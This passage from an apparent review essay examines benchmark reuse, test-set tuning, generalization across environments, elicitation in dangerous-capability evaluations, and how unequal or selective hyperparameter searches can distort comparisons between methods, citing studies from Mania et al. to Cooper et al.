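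The view that reused benchmarks still rank methods correctly assumes that all classifiers find the same images hard, and there is evidence that this is roughly true. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs, counting how often both were right or both were wrong. The average pair matched on 85 per cent of the images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes had been independent. All 66 classifiers were right on 28 per cent of the images and wrong on 5 per cent.

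This similarity also limits overfitting, because someone choosing among classifiers can gain by luck only on images where their results differ. The coin-flip predictors in the majority-vote example differed on about half the cases, which left a lot of room for lucky gains. Similarity also makes comparisons more accurate, since an unusually easy set of images helps every classifier. For two equally accurate classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.28 points if their mistakes were independent, and 0.17 points with the similarity that Mania and colleagues observed.

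Mania and colleagues calculate that if researchers fixed the list of classifiers in advance, they could score about 257,000 on those 50,000 images and have a 95 per cent chance that every score was within one percentage point of the classifier's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between classifiers raises that number about fourfold. Variants of a single design are even more similar. Twenty configurations from an automated search on CIFAR-10 matched on 97.5 per cent of the images.

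Similarity between models is probably only part of the explanation. Mania and colleagues also mention Blum and Hardt's point about researchers who in effect run the Ladder themselves, and evidence that overfitting is harder when a task has many categories.

### Tuning on the test set deliberately

The studies of Kaggle and of the rebuilt test sets compared finished models, and nobody knew how much each had been tuned on the test data. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tuned models on the test data themselves and measured the gain.

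Textbooks such as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advise against tuning on the same data used to report results. But Fregonara and colleagues list well-known projects that did so. For example, the developers of the language model BERT restarted training several times on the smaller tasks and kept the model that did best on the development set. Researchers commonly treat this set as the test set because the official test labels are secret.

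Their experiment covered eight network architectures on each of five benchmarks. For each run, they drew a training set at random from the pooled data and split the remaining examples equally into a validation set and a test set. They then trained 30 models, each with a random combination of settings, including the learning rate and the random seed for the starting weights. They scored all 30 models on both sets and picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. They did 30 runs for each architecture on each benchmark, training 36,000 models in total.

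Their measure of overfitting compares the two winners on the test set:

gap = test accuracy of the setting chosen on the test set − test accuracy of the setting chosen on the validation set

The gap cannot be negative, because the setting chosen on the test set has the highest test accuracy of the 30. It is zero when both rules pick the same setting. Since the two sets are the same size and come from the same data, neither rule should pick better settings on average. The mean gap therefore also estimates how much tuning on the test set inflates the reported score above the model's true accuracy.

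| Benchmark | Task | Test cases per run | Mean gap, lowest to highest architecture (points) | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | classify small pictures | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 48% |
| CoLA | judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 20% |
| MRPC | recognise paraphrases | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | classify simplified digits | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 41% |
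| RTE | judge whether one text follows from another | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 26% |

The gap was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, so tuning on the test set does inflate scores. But the effect was small, partly because the two rules often chose the same setting. They had picked the same model in nearly all the runs with no gap. When Fregonara and colleagues repeated the experiment for one MNIST-1D architecture with 100 settings per run and 10,000 test cases, 16 of the 30 runs had no gap, compared with 17 before.

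The rankings barely changed either. The architectures came out in the same order under both rules on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE. MRPC and CoLA each had one pair of adjacent architectures swap places, but the scores in each pair had been too close to separate reliably. The top architecture on each benchmark was the same under both rules.

Fregonara and colleagues also point out that in 35 of the 40 combinations, the mean gap was smaller than the ordinary variation in accuracy between runs. This is less reassuring than the stable rankings, because ordinary variation tends to cancel out over repeated runs, whereas tuning on the test set always pushes the score up.

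In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Schneider, Bischl and Feurer study a related problem, in which further tuning improves the validation score but leads to a setting that does worse on new data. They report that this did not happen at all in about 60 per cent of tuning runs, but that in about 10 per cent the search ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried. They consider the risk greatest with small data sets.

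### Limits of the tuning experiment

The stable rankings depend on everyone tuning in the same way. Fregonara and colleagues say that a model tuned on the test set has an advantage over one tuned on validation data. When they tuned language models on validation data for MRPC, DeBERTa came first with an average of 86.23 per cent and RoBERTa second with 85.96. RoBERTa averaged 87.13 when tuned on the test set, so it would have come first if only its developers had tuned that way. The runner-up could have taken first place in the same way on MNIST-1D and RTE, but not on CIFAR-10 or CoLA. There are also other ways in which some developers can prepare for a benchmark better than others.

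Fregonara and colleagues used random search, which draws every setting without looking at earlier scores. They acknowledge that a person tuning by hand, or a program that learns from earlier trials, could overfit more. Using random search limits what the experiment can show about the worst-case bounds, where large errors come from questions that depend on earlier answers. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, separates overfitting due to selection from adaptive overfitting. Fregonara and colleagues call their measure the "adaptive overfitting gap", but with random search it captures only overfitting due to selection, for which the theory predicts little harm.

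Thirty settings is a small number to try, and even the extra experiment tried only 100. Each gap also comes from a single search, whereas different groups run thousands of searches on a popular benchmark, and journals and conferences tend to publish the best results. The Kaggle study and the rebuilt test sets are better evidence about that cumulative effect. Fregonara and colleagues also did not test tasks where the answer is a number instead of a category, and they cite a suggestion that overfitting may be worse on those tasks.

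Some proponents of this view conclude that researchers should feel free to admit to tuning on the test set. The evidence supports them when the goal is to compare methods, everyone tunes in the same way, and there are thousands of test cases. It gives much less support for quoting the resulting score as a measurement.

### Rankings and safety thresholds

Hardt makes this distinction the main scientific defence of benchmarks. He argues that accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar data sets, but that rankings do to a surprising degree, which makes them the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. His strongest example is ImageNot, a data set of noisy web images that its creators matched to ImageNet in size but otherwise made as different as they could. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order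 as on ImageNet. Hardt develops the argument at length in a book he published with Princeton University Press in October 2026.

Rankings are enough for much of machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that the case for a new algorithm rests largely on whether it beats the best earlier one. An engineer choosing an architecture mainly needs to know which one will work best after training on their own data, and ImageNot is good evidence that a benchmark can help predict this.

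A safety claim usually needs more than a ranking. Someone deciding whether to release a system wants to know whether it causes harm rarely enough, or whether a monitor catches enough of its harmful actions. Even the safest of the available systems may be too dangerous to release.

A change in the test cases can leave a ranking intact and still make a decision based on the scores wrong. Suppose a company requires a monitor to catch 97 per cent of harmful actions, and two candidates catch 98 and 95 per cent in its tests. If their scores fell on new cases as the CIFAR-10 classifiers' scores did, they would catch about 93 and 88 per cent. The ranking would still be right, but the monitor that had passed would now fail, missing 7 per cent of harmful actions instead of 2. These figures are only illustrative, since there is no reason to expect a monitor to follow the CIFAR-10 formula exactly.

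Tuning on the test set can change whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark without changing its rank. On RTE, DistilBERT averaged 59.1 per cent when Fregonara and colleagues tuned it on validation data and 61.9 per cent when they tuned it on the test set. It came last both times, but it would have missed a pass mark of 60 per cent in the first case and reached it in the second.

With a large test set, tuning would probably be a smaller problem than a change in the images. Fregonara and colleagues took the models they had tuned for CIFAR-10 and tested them on the rebuilt images. Average accuracy was 86.2 per cent for settings chosen on validation data and 86.1 per cent for those chosen on the test set, compared with nearly 94 per cent on the original kind of image. The change of images therefore lowered accuracy by more than sixty times as much as tuning on the test set had raised it. The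 Kaggle results also suggest that an absolute score can stay accurate despite heavy reuse if the test set is large and the new cases come from the same source.

Safety tests are often much smaller than the five benchmarks, where the average gap was about half to one standard error of a single test score. If that proportion held for a test with 50 scenarios and a pass rate of 90 per cent, one random search over 30 settings would add two to four points to the score. This rough extrapolation may well be too low for a developer who redesigns the method after reading the failed scenarios. Safety tests also often have only two outcomes, pass and fail, so they lack whatever protection many categories provide.

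A ranking can still help with an absolute judgement if people already know how one of the ranked systems behaves in use. If a company has run a model for a year and counted its serious failures reliably, evidence that the next model ranks as safer gives the company some idea of how often that model will fail. But Hardt warns that rankings are less stable for language models, which developers often compare by combining scores from many different tasks. Adding a few weak models to such a comparison can change the order of the leading ones. The new model may also get more difficult or dangerous work than the old one, which would make the old failure rate a poor guide even if the ranking were correct.

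## The view that a method must be tested on environments its designer has not seen

A large, untouched test set measures how well a method does on new cases from the same source. A million fresh episodes of Mountain Car will give an accurate score, but a reader still won't know whether the method would work on a steeper hill or with a heavier car.

Simulators make this problem worse because they let a designer learn almost everything about one environment. Whiteson and colleagues contrast this with a fixed dataset. Its user is unsure exactly what source the data came from, so the best approach is to build a method that would do well on any source that could have produced it.

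In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) add that the fault does most harm to agents that learn while they operate. If an image classifier needs new settings for each task, finding them takes computer time. An agent that learns while it operates has to try the bad settings in the real environment and collects poor rewards during the search.

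### Drawing the test environments at random

Their remedy is to test each method on many environments drawn from a stated distribution. They call this a generalized environment and write it as G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of each. An evaluator draws a new environment from G for every test run, and the simplest overall score is the average over the runs. In a helicopter task from the Reinforcement Learning Competition, for instance, the agent must always hover in one place, but the wind differs from run to run and the agent has to find out how strong it is.

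Suppose the designer tests the invented robot and its vase in rooms where the task itself has an effect anywhere between 0 and 5, with every value equally likely and all else unchanged. The robot takes the detour when λ is above 0.2 and below 0.8 divided by the task's effect. With λ = 1, which never failed in the hallway, it behaves well in only 16 per cent of the rooms. With λ = 0.21 it behaves well in 76 per cent, and no setting can exceed 80 per cent. The wider test therefore shows both that λ = 1 was a poor choice and that the method itself has a limit.

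How much protection this gives depends on what the designer knows about G. In the open version of the protocol, the designer knows G and can draw unlimited practice environments from it, but can't predict which ones the evaluator will draw. An agent that does well across G and badly elsewhere counts as a success, since G defines which environments matter. Whiteson and colleagues accepted this in 2009, but by 2011 they also worried that G may be only a rough guess at the environments in which people will use the method. A designer who knows G can then exploit the errors in that guess, which they call uncertainty overfitting.

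The robot's best setting, a λ of 0.21, does well only because every detour in the test rooms reduces the robot's reward by 0.2. If detours in real rooms reduce it by 0.3, the robot will never take one at that setting and will either break the vase or stand still.

In the secret version, the evaluator hides G, gives the designer a fixed set of sample environments and tests the method on others. A sensible designer will then avoid fitting the method too closely to the samples, because many distributions could have produced them. Nobody has to write G down if someone can collect enough environments. But this version needs a neutral third party to keep the secret for as long as people want to compare methods. Whiteson and colleagues think that is probably feasible only for one-off events such as competitions. The open version works for comparisons made years apart.

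They also describe a method that doesn't require secrecy. For each round, the evaluator draws a distribution at random, then draws that round's environments from it. One round might have short detours and the next long ones, and the agent would have to work out which kind of round it was in. This takes many more runs, and someone still has to choose the distribution of distributions.

### A test of the protocol

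Whiteson and colleagues tested the open version on a feature whose benefit single-environment tests cannot show. Tile coding is a simple learning technique that divides each measurement, such as a car's position, into cells and learns a value for each cell. The designer normally has to specify the range of each measurement in advance. An adaptive version starts without these ranges and expands its grid whenever a value falls outside it. The adaptive version has no advantage on plain Mountain Car, because a designer can find the ranges by running the simulator.

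The researchers made random variants of three standard tasks, including Mountain Car. They added noise to the results of actions and distorted the agent's readings by scaling, shifting and inverting them, so the ranges differed greatly from one variant to the next. Then they compared three kinds of agent:

- an adaptive agent that started with no information about the ranges
- a baseline agent with one fixed range, wide enough for every variant
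- a "cheater" that received the correct range for each variant

Each kind of agent had the same tuning budget. The researchers ran 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 tuning environments, kept the one with the best average, and ran it once on each of 100 new environments. The adaptive agent beat the baseline on all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater.

This is evidence for the protocol more than for adaptive tile coding, because Whiteson and colleagues say they designed the distribution to favour the adaptive agent. They argue that such a test can detect a kind of adaptability that single-environment tests miss.

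The experiment also showed a problem with averaging. The scale of rewards is arbitrary, and multiplying the rewards in one environment by a thousand makes that environment dominate the average. The alternative is to count how often one agent beats another in the same environment. When the researchers pooled the three tasks, the adaptive agent with the best average did significantly worse on this count than the one they had selected by head-to-head comparison. An evaluator who draws the environments fairly can therefore still influence which agent wins by choosing how to summarize the results.

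### Agents that memorised their levels

For some years few researchers took up the proposal, and agents continued to train and take their tests in the same games. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured what this practice could hide. Their agents moved through small mazes, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, and the highest possible score in any maze was 2.1. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of mazes and then tested them on new ones from the same generator. These are the averages for the three best agents that used an image-processing network:

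| Mazes in training | Score on training mazes | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Anyone looking only at the training mazes would have judged all four groups perfect. But the agents trained on ten mazes scored below zero on new ones, as untrained agents tend to, so they had learned almost nothing they could use elsewhere.

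In another version, the researchers decided at random whether each object in a training maze was good or bad, so there was no general rule to learn. Agents still scored 2.0 on a thousand such mazes, presumably by memorising them.

Researchers had been adding randomness to the test to guard against memorisation, for example by starting the agent in a random place or sometimes making it repeat its last action. Zhang and colleagues found that badly overfitted agents still scored highly on their training mazes despite this randomness. They recommended separate training and test levels even for games that already contain chance events.

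The study shows the danger of testing in familiar environments, but the failure went away with more mazes from the same generator, so it was closer to ordinary overfitting to a small sample than to environment overfitting.

Using separate levels for training and testing soon became normal practice. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates each level from a number. Agents trained on 100 levels solved 99 per cent of those levels and 67 per cent of new ones. With 16,000 training levels and a larger network, they solved 98.0 and 97.8 per cent. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the idea to a suite of games called Procgen and recommended training on 500 levels of each game and testing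 on others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported that the standard number of training levels was by then 200, and that almost every other benchmark for generalisation had a similar structure.

CoinRun later provided a clear example of what fresh levels can miss. Its generator always puts the coin at the far right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to run right, which had always earned the reward. The generator can produce more than four billion levels, and none of them would have exposed the mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during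 training was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

### Skill that a developer can buy

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score on a known task is weak evidence of any general ability, because a developer can achieve that score without the system having such ability.

One way a designer can tune a method to a known test is to build in knowledge of how to solve it. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests using a method its programmer had worked out for that type of puzzle. Chollet says of such programs that "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's".

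The other way is to add training data. Chollet's example is a table that pairs situations with good responses and handles each new situation by looking up the most similar one stored. Given unlimited data from a video game, such a table could reach any level of skill without becoming better at handling anything unfamiliar. He sees a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of its release to the public, players well below champion level had found strategies that reliably beat it.

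Chollet therefore distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation, which an ordinary test set measures, is success in situations the system has not seen before. Developer-aware generalisation is success in situations neither the system nor its developer has seen. The two are the same if the developer counts as part of the system.

He gives the idea a mathematical form. Let H(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is available for free. The developer-aware difficulty of a task is then

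difficulty = H(solution | training solution, initial system) / H(solution)

Here the solution is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and the training solution is the shortest one that does as well as possible in training. If the solution takes 1,000 bits and 900 of them follow from the training solution and whatever the developer built in, the difficulty is 0.1. The difficulty is essentially zero for a Mountain Car agent that starts with the best solution built in. Chollet's measure of intelligence multiplies skill by this difficulty, divides by the sum of built-in knowledge and experience, and averages over tasks, so an agent with a perfect score can be given almost no credit.

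Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, and Chollet concedes that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. But the formula shows why he is dissatisfied with CoinRun. The developers have the level generator, so they can produce as much training data as they like, and the new levels come from a distribution they already know. The same criticism applies to the open version of the generalized environment. The secret version comes closer to his standard, to the extent that the hidden environments differ from the samples.

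Chollet suggests that an arbiter could take a known game, design related games with different rules and keep them from the developers. The score would depend on how much practice the system needed to master each one. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers did something similar. Teams submitted their training code, and the organisers ran it on the 16 public Procgen games and four new ones that the teams never had access to. In the part that measured generalisation, agents trained on 200 levels of each game and were tested on 1,000 randomly chosen levels.

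The winning entry averaged 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for the organisers' baseline. The second-placed team reached 0.53 with the same basic algorithm as the baseline, mainly by penalising large weights in the network and tuning the settings carefully. This suggests that tuning can produce gains that carry over to new levels. The result is weaker evidence about new games, because public games made up four-fifths of the average. The organisers also scored each team by the best of three runs, so luck had some influence on the scores.

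Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. He kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private. People wrote most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer might have reverse-engineered a program that generated them.

Keeping test puzzles hidden may no longer be enough to prevent overfitting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) asserts that developers have overfitted to the first two versions of ARC, deliberately or not, because the hidden puzzles are too similar to the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competitions, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how this could happen. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the results, using millions of puzzles if necessary. The foundation concludes that hidden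 tasks must now differ in kind from anything public.

### Who chooses the environments

Someone still has to choose the distribution, and that choice can decide the result. If the robot's designer had declared that tasks in real rooms have effects between 0 and 0.8, λ = 1 would have scored perfectly.

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an idea of how much the choice matters. They took six simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and varied physical properties such as mass and length. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, succeeded 78 per cent of the time when both training and testing used the default values, 71 per cent when both used a moderate range around them, and 48 per cent when the test conditions lay outside the training conditions. For a one-legged hopping robot, the figures were 86, 40 and 10 per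 cent. The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the ranges, which they picked by hand so that an agent trained on the default values would struggle in the moderate range and fail in the extreme one.

Researchers have no neutral distribution of test environments to choose. Kirk and colleagues argue that improving generalisation in some settings could harm it in others, so researchers have to say which kind they want. Chollet likewise ties his measure of intelligence to a chosen range of tasks, and regards the value of one range over another as entirely subjective. Kirk and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that consist only of randomly generated levels, because researchers cannot control precisely what changes between levels. They recommend combining generated levels with features the experimenter can set. The position of the coin in CoinRun would be one such feature.

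The objection is correct, but it doesn't favour going back to a single environment, which is also a choice of distribution and a very narrow one. The advantage of a stated distribution is that other people can dispute it. Readers told only that λ = 1 worked in a hallway may not think of storerooms, but if they know the test covered effects from 0 to 0.8, they can ask what happens at 5, and someone other than the designer can run that test.

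### Tools built for one job

Another objection is that many useful machines need to do only one thing. A helicopter controller doesn't have to solve Mountain Car, and making it general might make it a worse controller. Whiteson and colleagues accept this, since they object only to adapting a method to the test at the expense of the environments it is meant for. In 2009 they suggested that researchers might make faster progress by starting with highly specific classes of problem and broadening them gradually. Chollet agrees that testing a single skill is appropriate when people want the system to do only that task, exactly as specified.

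That condition is strict. Chollet remarks that winning Kaggle models are often too specialised to use on the real version of the problem. Even a narrow job usually involves some variation, such as changes in the wind when flying the helicopter. Whiteson and colleagues argue that if the target were one fully known environment, there would be little reason to use a learning agent, since a designer could calculate the best behaviour beforehand.

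A designer might know in advance every environment that a robot built for one unchanging hallway will face, but cannot know this for a side-effect penalty meant for rooms in general, because those include rooms the designer has never thought about.

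## The view that tuning is legitimate if it is counted and reported

No method could do well in every environment, even if its designer foresaw them all. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases if every possible problem counts equally. Suppose a method has to answer yes or no on three new cases. There are eight possible sets of right answers, and each case is a yes in four of them and a no in the other four, so any predictions will average 1.5 right out of 3. To beat chance, a method needs assumptions that suit its environment.

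On this view, tuning is one legitimate way to choose assumptions. In the hallway example, λ = 1 is an assumption about how much a vase matters compared with a longer walk. The designer did nothing wrong by choosing it after trying four values, as long as they report the results for all four.

The theorem shows that methods need assumptions, but not that designers have to choose new ones for each test. Most of the problems it covers have no pattern, whereas most real problems do, and a general assumption, such as that similar cases tend to have similar answers, may work on a wide range of real tasks.

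A better argument is that people tune the systems they use, so an untuned score describes a system nobody would deploy. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles using settings tuned for a collection of news text, and its perplexity was 83.2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Retuning the settings for the Wikipedia articles reduced it to 69.1.

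A comparison is also unfair if the baseline, the established method that a new one has to beat, hasn't been tuned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the baseline as an experimental control and recommends tuning it with at least as much care and computation as the new method. Giving both methods identical settings doesn't solve the problem because, as *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out, settings chosen for the baseline may put the new method at a disadvantage.

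### Testing for dangerous capabilities

In a test for dangerous capabilities, too little tuning is often the more serious mistake. A model may fail to break into a simulated computer network because the evaluator wrote a poor prompt or gave it no tools. A criminal would try other prompts and add the tools. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that without it, evaluators may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training computation.

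The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that adequate safety testing should include training the model on tasks similar to the test, which would look like cheating in ordinary benchmarking. The post also quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, admitting that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

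Evaluators can't try everything, so they have to decide how much effort is enough. METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes that they start with very basic elicitation, then study the remaining failures and treat the ones that more work could easily fix differently from the rest. The aim is to estimate what a moderate effort could achieve without making all of that effort. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that evaluators may be unable to match a state with large resources and specialised expertise. It adds that such a state might not bother with a model that is no better than its own experts, but could invest heavily in a model that is better than them.

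A failed test is therefore evidence only about the effort the evaluator made. *Declare and Justify* (2024) treats adequate elicitation as an assumption that evaluators should state and defend. Success after heavy tuning shows what a determined user could get from the model if they could tune it the same way, but not how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### How much a tuning budget can add

A tuning budget is the number of settings that researchers try, or the computation they use to try them, before they report a result. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting the expected best score at each budget, instead of only the best score found.

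Suppose that randomly chosen settings give a method scores spread evenly between 70 and 80. A single trial will average 75. With n trials, the scores divide the range into n + 1 gaps of equal average size, and the best score is on average one gap below the top:

expected best = 80 − 10 / (n + 1)

| Settings tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75 |
| 4 | 78 |
| 9 | 79 |
| 49 | 79.8 |

A researcher who tries 49 settings for a new method and one for the baseline should expect a lead of 4.8 points even if the two methods are identical. Most of that lead comes from the first few trials. Fresh test data wouldn't show that the researcher had wrongly credited the method with a gain that came from trying more settings, because the best setting would still score close to 80.

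Researchers don't normally know how the scores are spread, but they can estimate it from a random search they have already run. Dodge and colleagues use the formula

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(score ≤ v)ⁿ − P(score < v)ⁿ]

where the sum covers every score v in the search and the bracket is the probability that v is the best of n. If five trials scored 71, 73, 76, 78 and 79, the expected best of two is 77.1. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. The formula allows the same trial to count twice. Averaging the better score over the ten pairs of different trials gives 77.5.

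Dodge and colleagues used their method to compare logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a neural network at judging the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the network did with more. A paper that reported only the winner after 50 trials would therefore mislead someone who could run only five.

They also estimated how much tuning had gone into published scores. One paper had introduced a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and compared its new model with three others. In a random search, the simplest baseline needed about 2 trials to match its published score, while the new model needed about 20. With many trials, all four models beat their published scores, and the leading model changed with the number of trials.

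Readers could rarely tell from a paper how much tuning had been done. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, Dodge and colleagues found that 74 per cent gave at least some of the best-performing settings, but only 10 per cent gave the number of trials and 8 per cent gave the ranges searched.

### Reruns with equal tuning

Melis and colleagues tested whether two newer designs for language models were really better than the LSTM, a standard design from 1997. They used an automatic tuner on all three, with the same limits on model size. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. These are perplexities on the news text, for models of similar size:

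| Design | Earlier published result | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (designed by an automated search) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first, beating NAS by more than the 1.0 that Melis and colleagues considered a statistically robust difference. It also came first on the Wikipedia articles. They thought the highway network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. Some of the improvement came from specifying the models more carefully than earlier papers had, rather than from tuning.

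A more recent example concerns optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's internal numbers at each step of training. AdamW is the usual choice for language models, and inventors of new optimizers have often claimed that theirs train models up to twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated this until no change did. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the best ones' advantage fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

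Much of the advantage claimed for the new optimizers had come from a weak baseline. Several earlier papers had used the same published AdamW recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only its learning rate could double the training speed of a small model, as much as most of the new optimizers had promised. The inventors of Soap, one of the new optimizers, had tuned AdamW separately. Their claimed speed-up of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

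Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the finding that the new optimizers' advantage shrinks as models grow. Large models take too much computation to tune fully, so researchers tune small ones and extrapolate the settings. Using their own extrapolation rules, Qiu and colleagues found that three of the new optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect rules, the advantage quickly vanished. Small errors matter because a 2 per cent change in a model's prediction error can correspond to a 40 per cent change in the estimated computation.

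Wen and colleagues also extrapolated the settings for their largest models. They checked the extrapolation with a full sweep of AdamW's settings at that size, so poorer settings for the rival optimizers could explain part of the disagreement. The two studies differ in other ways too, and the size of the gain for large models remains uncertain, but both estimates are well below a factor of two.

Unequal tuning is still common. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 papers proposing improvements to LoRA, a low-compute way of adapting a language model by training a small set of added numbers. The researchers used a fixed learning rate in 46 of these papers. When Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate for plain LoRA and nine of its variants, the best scores were all within 1 to 2 per cent of each other. In research on graph data, such as molecules and social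 networks, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67 per cent of the papers it analysed reported a significantly lower score for at least one method than had already been published elsewhere.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) helps explain how a fixed learning rate can make a method look like an advance. At a very low rate, a variant called LoRA-GA solved 64 per cent of a set of maths problems, while plain LoRA solved 53 per cent. LoRA-GA's gradients, which determine each adjustment to the model, start out about 100 times larger, so it can learn at a rate that is too low for plain LoRA. Plain LoRA could get much of the same benefit from a higher rate.

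### What counts as an equal budget

These reruns are good evidence that researchers should count tuning, but they don't show what to count. Dodge and colleagues doubt that there is any simple way to make a comparison fair. Two methods may have different settings to search, so the same number of trials can cover one method's settings much better than the other's. A trial may also take far longer for one method, and researchers with years of experience using an older method may have narrowed its search to good values before anyone starts counting.

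Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, show that the choice of what to count can change which optimizer wins. They compared AdamW with Muon, a new optimizer, using a budget of 23 candidate settings. Muon had the lower test error in all 20 main comparisons when both optimizers trained on the same amount of data. When they counted training time instead, AdamW did 3 to 7 per cent better on language models, because Muon's steps took longer. Muon also lost more when the researchers could try only some of the candidates.

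Some conclusions are safe even when tuning budgets differ. Dodge and colleagues note that if the method with the smaller budget wins, more tuning would only increase its lead. But a win for the method with the larger budget could be due to the method, the budget or both.

### How honest searches can reach opposite conclusions

The main criticism of this view is that researchers can count and report every trial and still reach a conclusion that depends on where they chose to search. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, call this hyperparameter deception, though it doesn't require intent to deceive.

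The main example from Cooper and colleagues also concerns optimizers. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older and simpler optimizer, trained better image classifiers than Adam, from which AdamW was developed. They tuned the learning rate for both and left Adam's other settings at their usual values. Cooper and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result. Then they tuned ε (epsilon), an Adam setting that most people leave alone, and Adam did just as well as SGD.

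Adam adjusts each of the model's internal numbers by

step = α × m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Dividing by √v gives each number its own step size, which is the main point of Adam. The usual ε is 0.00000001 and is there only to prevent division by almost zero. But Cooper and colleagues searched values as high as 10¹². At that size √v makes no practical difference, so Adam divides every m by the same constant. With α raised to compensate, it behaves almost exactly like Heavy Ball, a version of SGD with momentum. Cooper and colleagues knew this beforehand and were confident that they could make Adam match Heavy Ball.

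Both experiments can be correct, because SGD beat Adam with the usual ε but not Adam with the best ε. Wilson and colleagues had made a broad claim about two families of optimizers, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that a narrower claim might have avoided the problem. Testing for statistical significance did not prevent it, because repeating a run with different random seeds shows how much the results vary within one search, but not what a different search would have found.

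The second example doesn't need extreme settings. Cooper and colleagues trained a language model with two other optimizers, Nesterov and Heavy Ball. Nesterov did better when they tried learning rates of 1, 5, 10 and so on up to 40 in steps of 5, but Heavy Ball did better when they tried only 10, 20, 30 and 40. A reader would probably have accepted either list.

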